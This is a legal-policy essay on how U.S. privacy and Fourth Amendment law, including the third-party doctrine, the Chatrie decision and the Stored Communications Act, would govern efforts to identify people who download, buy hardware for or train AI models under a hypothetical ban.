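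### What each company knows

An investigation would probably start with companies because there are far fewer companies than computer owners, and they already keep records for their own purposes. Chip makers and shops know who bought which card. A cloud provider, which rents out computers over the internet, knows how many chips each customer used, for how long and who paid. Hugging Face has download logs, and an internet provider knows which household was using an IP address at a given time.

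To find the hobbyist, agents would have to combine two of these records. Hugging Face could give them an internet address and a time, and her internet provider could match those to a name and street address. But no general federal law makes internet providers keep such records, so agents may be unable to trace an old download. The provider could say little about the download itself, because Hugging Face encrypts its connections. It would have seen about 5 GB arrive from the site, but many lawful models there are about that size.

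### Bank slips and dialled numbers

The third-party doctrine makes many of these records easy to get. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), agents investigating an illegal whiskey distillery obtained a suspect's cheques and deposit slips from his banks. The Supreme Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them because he had voluntarily given the information to the banks and so took the risk that they would pass it on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a robbery suspect had dialled from home, which the phone company had recorded for the police.

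Tech Policy Press points out that the doctrine, taken literally, would let police read anyone's email without a warrant because a company stores it. The Court first limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had used a phone company's records to show that Timothy Carpenter was near several robberies when they happened. The Court held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search. It reasoned that the records reveal far more about a person than a deposit slip does, and that nobody really chooses to share them, because a working phone creates them automatically. The Court left *Miller* and *Smith* in place.

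### Nineteen phones near a credit union

The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned a search that began with a database instead of a suspect. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police did not know who he was, but he had appeared to be talking on a phone. They got a warrant ordering Google to find every phone within 150 metres of the building during the hour around the robbery. Google's Location History service recorded each user's position about every two minutes. The company first gave police data on 19 users without their names. Police chose nine for a closer look, then had Google identify three, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

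The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to share it by turning the service on. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments. It said that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". Justice Gorsuch wondered whether the majority was giving the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial".

The Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid. Even if it was not, that court could let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. Police now need a warrant for this kind of search, except in an emergency, but exactly what makes one valid is unsettled.

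### Everyone who downloaded the model

A demand that Hugging Face identify everyone who downloaded a named model would also start from a database, but the government would have a better argument than it had against Chatrie. The log for one model reveals one fact about each person, while location records can reveal visits to a doctor, a church or a lover. The Supreme Court also stressed that people use Location History as a personal journal, which they can consult and edit. The hobbyist has probably never seen Hugging Face's log and cannot edit it. Several federal appeals courts have also held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their internet addresses.

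She could answer that downloading software is ordinary, and that a person's choice of model may reveal what they read and think about. Justice Alito, dissenting in *Chatrie*, asked whether police would now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases or Google searches. He thought the third-party doctrine still covered both, but said the majority had given no clear way to tell.

State courts disagree about whether records of people's internet searches are private. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) compares two cases in which police asked Google who had looked up an address where a crime took place. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), about a fatal arson, Colorado's supreme court held that this was a search under the state constitution. The lead opinion in Pennsylvania's *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* concluded that ordinary internet users have no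 expectation of privacy in such records because they can avoid creating them, for instance by using printed material at a library. That reasoning applies less well to AI models, because libraries are unlikely to lend them and almost any way of getting one online leaves a record with somebody. Even BitTorrent shows each user's internet address to other users.

*Chatrie v. United States*, an advisory from NACDL, the criminal defence lawyers' association that litigated the case, urges lawyers to challenge rulings like Pennsylvania's again. It argues that the decision should also protect AI chats and might restrict police monitoring of file-sharing networks. Some courts may agree, but a list of people who downloaded one file looks more like the dialled numbers in *Smith* than a record of someone's movements. A judge today would probably let the government get the list without a warrant, though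 with less confidence than before June 2026.

If a judge required a warrant, the government might get one more easily than in *Chatrie*. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that a warrant for location data was an unconstitutional general warrant because Google had to search 592 million accounts to comply. Hugging Face might need to search only the log for one model. And if the law banned downloading the model, nearly every download from the United States logged after the ban would be a possible crime, whereas most people whose location data places them near a robbery are bystanders.

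Downloads from before the ban are different, because each one was lawful. Suppose 200,000 people downloaded the model while it was legal and a quarter of them kept it. A person on the list would then have a 1 in 4 chance of having the model, compared with 1 in 200 for owners of suitable graphics cards in the earlier example. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the Supreme Court found probable cause to arrest all three men in a car that contained cocaine. But police in that case had already found the cocaine, and here they would still be looking for the model. A judge might reasonably want more evidence before letting agents search 200,000 homes, three-quarters of which would not contain the model.

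### The users of a car app

The Justice Department made a similar demand in 2026. It had sued EZ Lynk, a company based in the Cayman Islands, in 2021 for allegedly selling devices that disable pollution controls in cars, which the company denies. In March and April 2026, according to PPC Land, the department subpoenaed Apple and Google for details of anyone who had downloaded EZ Lynk's app. It also asked Amazon and Walmart for the names and addresses of people who had bought the device. The demands covered at least 100,000 people. Privacy Guides Community's *DOJ is Demanding Apple and Google Identify Users of this Car App* (2026), a repost of a Forbes article, calls this a rare use of subpoenas and compares it to a 2019 demand concerning more than 10,000 users of an app for rifle scopes.

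A court ruled in June that the Justice Department could not make Apple and Google hand over the data, according to Privacy Guides' *DOJ Stopped From Requiring Apple and Google to Hand Over the Data* (2026). The ruling is only somewhat encouraging for people who download models, because the government was suing the seller and the drivers were at most potential witnesses. Under a ban on downloading or possession, the people on the list would be the suspects, so prosecutors would have a stronger reason to want their names.

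The First Amendment may also protect such a list, if downloading a model is enough like buying a book. In 2007 prosecutors in Wisconsin wanted Amazon to identify 120 people who had bought used books from a man they suspected of tax fraud. A magistrate judge worried that readers would be afraid to buy books online if they thought the government was watching. He had Amazon write to the customers instead and ask for volunteer witnesses. That approach works for finding witnesses, but few people would volunteer that they have a banned model.

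The hobbyist might never learn that the government had asked a company for her name. For example, subpoenas from the immigration agency ICE usually become public only if the company reports them, or if it tells the user and the user goes to court (Trujillo 2026, *A List of ICE Subpoenas to Tech Companies*). In most cases the company decides whether to resist, although it has less to lose than the customer.

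### What a cloud provider could report

Cloud providers hold both records about their customers and the customers' own data. Lu concludes that the government can probably require Amazon, Microsoft and Google to report who uses their machines to train AI, how those customers paid, how much computing power they used and when. Providers already record these things for ordinary business reasons, so *Smith* applies. The First Amendment limits laws that force companies to speak, but it generally lets the government require them to disclose plain, undisputed facts if doing so is not too burdensome.

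Those figures would go a long way towards enforcing a limit on training. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days and uses 40% of their speed:

1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 10^24 operations

That is MIRI's limit, and the provider could work it out without looking at any data. But the provider could not tell from the figures whether the customer had trained a chatbot or a weather model. A ban based on what a model can do, like the one Sanders and Casar propose, would require more information. Lu thinks that asking a provider to judge whether a customer's model could help hackers would require it to give an opinion, which might bring strict scrutiny.

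The contents are much better protected. All three companies encrypt stored data and let customers hold their own keys. They also offer confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data encrypted or isolated while working on it, so that even the company running the machine cannot read it. Lu argues that a customer who uses these tools has a reasonable expectation of privacy, like someone who locks a briefcase. Orin Kerr had argued in 2001 that encryption does not create one. He compared it to writing in a foreign language, which gives the writer no right to stop the police from translating it. *Chatrie*, decided after Lu wrote, favours Lu's conclusion because the Supreme Court treated emails, documents and photographs on Google's servers as things that users reasonably regard as their own, whether or not they encrypt them.

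A provider might claim that its customers agreed to searches in its terms of service, but courts are divided on this. In 2020, a federal trial judge in California held that a man had consented to Microsoft's scan of his files by accepting its terms. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), however, the Sixth Circuit held that an internet provider's right to look at emails did not end its customers' privacy in them. Lu notes that none of the three big cloud companies expressly says in its terms that it will monitor customers' content for the police.

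### When a company becomes the police

The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government. If Google searches a customer's files for its own reasons and reports a crime, its search does not violate the Amendment. But if the government gets a company to search, the company becomes the government's agent, and the same limits apply as if an officer had searched.

Courts use several tests to decide when a company's search counts as a government search. Lu explains that the Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits ask whether the government knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help the police or serve its own ends. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits ask, among other things, whether the government compelled the search. Scans for child abuse images usually count as private searches, because companies can say that such images would hurt their business. Federal law doesn't require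 companies to scan for these images, though they must report any they find.

A duty to report banned training runs that a provider already knew about would probably be safe for the same reason, but a duty to inspect customers' models would not be, because there is no public sign that cloud companies inspect them now, and the companies advertise that they can't. Lu concludes that a provider forced to inspect models would probably be a government agent, so the search would have to meet the Fourth Amendment's requirements.

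That reasoning also applies to compulsory scanning on home computers. Apple's 2021 plan to scan photos for abuse images was voluntary. It covered only photos that owners chose to send to Apple's cloud servers, and Apple could have argued that it did not want such images there. If Congress had required the same software, the scan would have been hard to call private. If Congress required a scanner for banned models on every computer, including those that send nothing to a cloud, the scan would almost certainly count as the government's. The hobbyist could then challenge the scan as though a government agent had installed the scanner.

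The government could not avoid the Fourth Amendment by encouraging companies to search instead of ordering them to. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that federal rules allowed but did not require railways to run. Officials had removed the legal obstacles to the tests and made clear that they wanted the results. A law that protected software companies from lawsuits if they scanned for models, and gave the government a right to the reports, would look similar.

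If a company decided entirely on its own to scan for banned models and report matches to the police, the Fourth Amendment probably would not stop it. An antivirus maker could do this by adding the models to the list of dangerous software that its program already compares files with. Some antivirus programs even flag hacking tools that the owner installed on purpose. People's main protection may be the company's fear that customers would switch to another product. Apple dropped its plan because of criticism rather than a court ruling.

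### The iPhone in San Bernardino

Lu's boldest claim is that the government cannot make cloud companies write software to decrypt their customers' data, because that would be compelled speech. The best-known test came in 2016, after two attackers had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had an iPhone that one of them had used, but the phone could erase its contents after ten wrong passcodes. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software to disable this feature so that agents could try every code.

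Apple objected that no statute allowed such an order and that, because code is speech, the government was forcing it to say something it disagreed with. The FBI then got into the phone with outside help and dropped the case in March 2016, before the judge ruled on Apple's objections. In a separate drug case in Brooklyn, another magistrate judge refused to make Apple unlock an iPhone, but he relied on the limits of the statute and did not decide the free speech argument.

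The dispute therefore set no precedent for Lu's claim, and there are good reasons to doubt the claim. The best-known opinion on code as speech, *Bernstein*, no longer has legal force, and *Corley* let the government restrict code because of what it does. A program that unlocks a phone would run on a laboratory machine, and nobody would need to read it. Since 1994, a federal law has also required phone companies to build their networks so that police can carry out wiretaps, and no court has struck that law down as compelled speech.

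Lu answers that encryption expresses a company's public commitment to privacy, and that forcing the company to break it would make the company act against its own promises. The harm to the company is real, but laws often make companies break promises. The argument is stronger when the company must also add its digital signature to the new software so that customers' devices will trust it. Lu's practical objection is better still, because a way into every customer's data would expose huge amounts of innocent material, while a determined criminal could encrypt his own files before uploading them. A court that accepted this objection could reach Lu's result through the Fourth Amendment without deciding whether the software is speech.

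### What the privacy statutes add

Congress has protected some records that the Constitution may not. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers companies that carry messages or store and process data for the public. It sets three levels of protection:

- For a customer's name, address, payment details and assigned internet address, officials need only a subpoena.
- For more detailed records, they need a court order based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation.
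- For contents, they generally need a warrant. The act's text allows less for some older material, but *Warshak* held that the Constitution requires a warrant for email, and large companies insist on one.

The act also bars these companies from volunteering such information to the government, with exceptions such as one for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. Officials who feared that a model was about to cause a catastrophe would probably ask companies to use that exception.

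The act clearly covers cloud providers, and it does not cover shops that sell graphics cards. Its coverage of Hugging Face is less certain. The site stores models for the people who upload them, but a visitor who only downloads a file may not count as its customer. Congress passed a law in 1988 to protect video rental records after a newspaper published a list of films that a Supreme Court nominee had rented, but it has passed no similar law for people who download models.

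The Wiretap Act protects communications in transit. To read them, federal agents need an order from a judge, who must find probable cause and decide that ordinary methods have failed, are unlikely to work or are too dangerous. An order lasts at most 30 days, and agents must try not to collect irrelevant conversations. A wiretap would be a poor way to catch someone downloading a model, since agents would see only encrypted traffic. The standard is much lower for recording just the addresses that a computer contacts. A judge must approve the request if a government lawyer certifies that the information is relevant to an investigation.

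The optical taps in *AI 2040: Plan A* would be a much bigger problem under the Wiretap Act if they let officials read people's conversations with AI models without individual orders. Congress could change the act to allow this, but the taps would still have to satisfy the Constitution. A permanent tap on everyone would be much broader than the eavesdropping allowed by the state law that the Supreme Court struck down in *Berger v. New York* (1967), which let police listen for two months at a time without describing the conversations they wanted.

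| Who holds the information | What officials want | What they would usually need |
|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | Buyer's name and address | Subpoena |
| Hugging Face | Accounts and addresses that downloaded a model | Subpoena or court order; perhaps a warrant after *Chatrie* |
| Internet provider | Household that used an address | Subpoena |
| Internet provider | Contents of live traffic | Wiretap order |
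| Cloud provider | Detailed usage logs | Court order |
| Cloud provider | Stored files and models | Warrant |
| Data broker | Whatever it sells | Payment |

### Buying what a warrant would get

The last row of the table shows a gap in the law. The Stored Communications Act stops a covered company from giving customer records to the government, but lets it give them to other businesses, including data brokers, which collect and sell personal information. The act usually doesn't cover brokers, so they may sell the records to anyone, including the police. Criminal Legal News describes federal agencies buying location data from the advertising industry and using it much as police used Google's records in *Chatrie*, but without a warrant.

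Agencies argue that buying something on the open market is not a search. *Chatrie* did not decide whether they are right, because the police there had compelled Google to hand over its data. NACDL thinks the ruling could still help limit purchases. Its argument has some force, since location data reveals just as much about a person when an agency pays for it. But the seller provides the data voluntarily, and courts have usually let officials use what private companies freely offer to the public.

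The most useful data for the government to buy when enforcing a ban on models might be lists of people who bought powerful graphics cards or visited websites about running models at home. Neither list would be enough for a warrant by itself, but either could help agents choose whom to look at more closely.

The House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199. The bill would have required agencies to get a court order for data they now buy, but the Senate never voted on it. Members of both parties included a similar ban in a broader bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which they reintroduced in 2026.

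### Know-your-customer rules

Officials can only demand records that exist, so a government might first require companies to keep them. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to keep records of their customers' transactions, and the Supreme Court upheld that duty in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). Two years later, in *Miller*, the Court let agents obtain a customer's records even though the act had required the banks to keep them. Congress could probably do the same for chips and cloud computing, by requiring companies to keep records and then letting officials subpoena them.

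In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed such a rule for cloud companies. It would have required them to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. According to Lu, a report would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment, email, phone number and internet address. The proposal mainly concerned general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters, so it probably would not have covered training a model the size of the hobbyist's. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting duty. The identity checks were based on an order from his first term.

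Providers would not have had to include American customers in these reports, but they would have had to ask those customers enough questions to establish that they were American. Lu also describes how a customer could evade the rule by using a shell company or stolen identity papers, or by dividing a large project into parts. For example, someone could split 10^24 operations evenly across accounts with ten different companies, and each company would see only 10^23.

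The Commerce Department's chip export rule of January 2026 lets companies apply, case by case, to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. The government had previously refused almost all such applications. One condition is that the Chinese buyer screens its customers, so that it does not rent the chips to people who are barred from using them. The rule covers exporters and their foreign customers. That same month the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use American chips over the internet.

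None of these measures covers an American who buys a graphics card in a shop or runs a model at home. A domestic rule could identify buyers of more than 16 H100s without affecting many people, because few can afford that much hardware. If Congress extended the rule to gaming cards, it would create a list of tens of millions of people, nearly all of whom bought their cards to play games.
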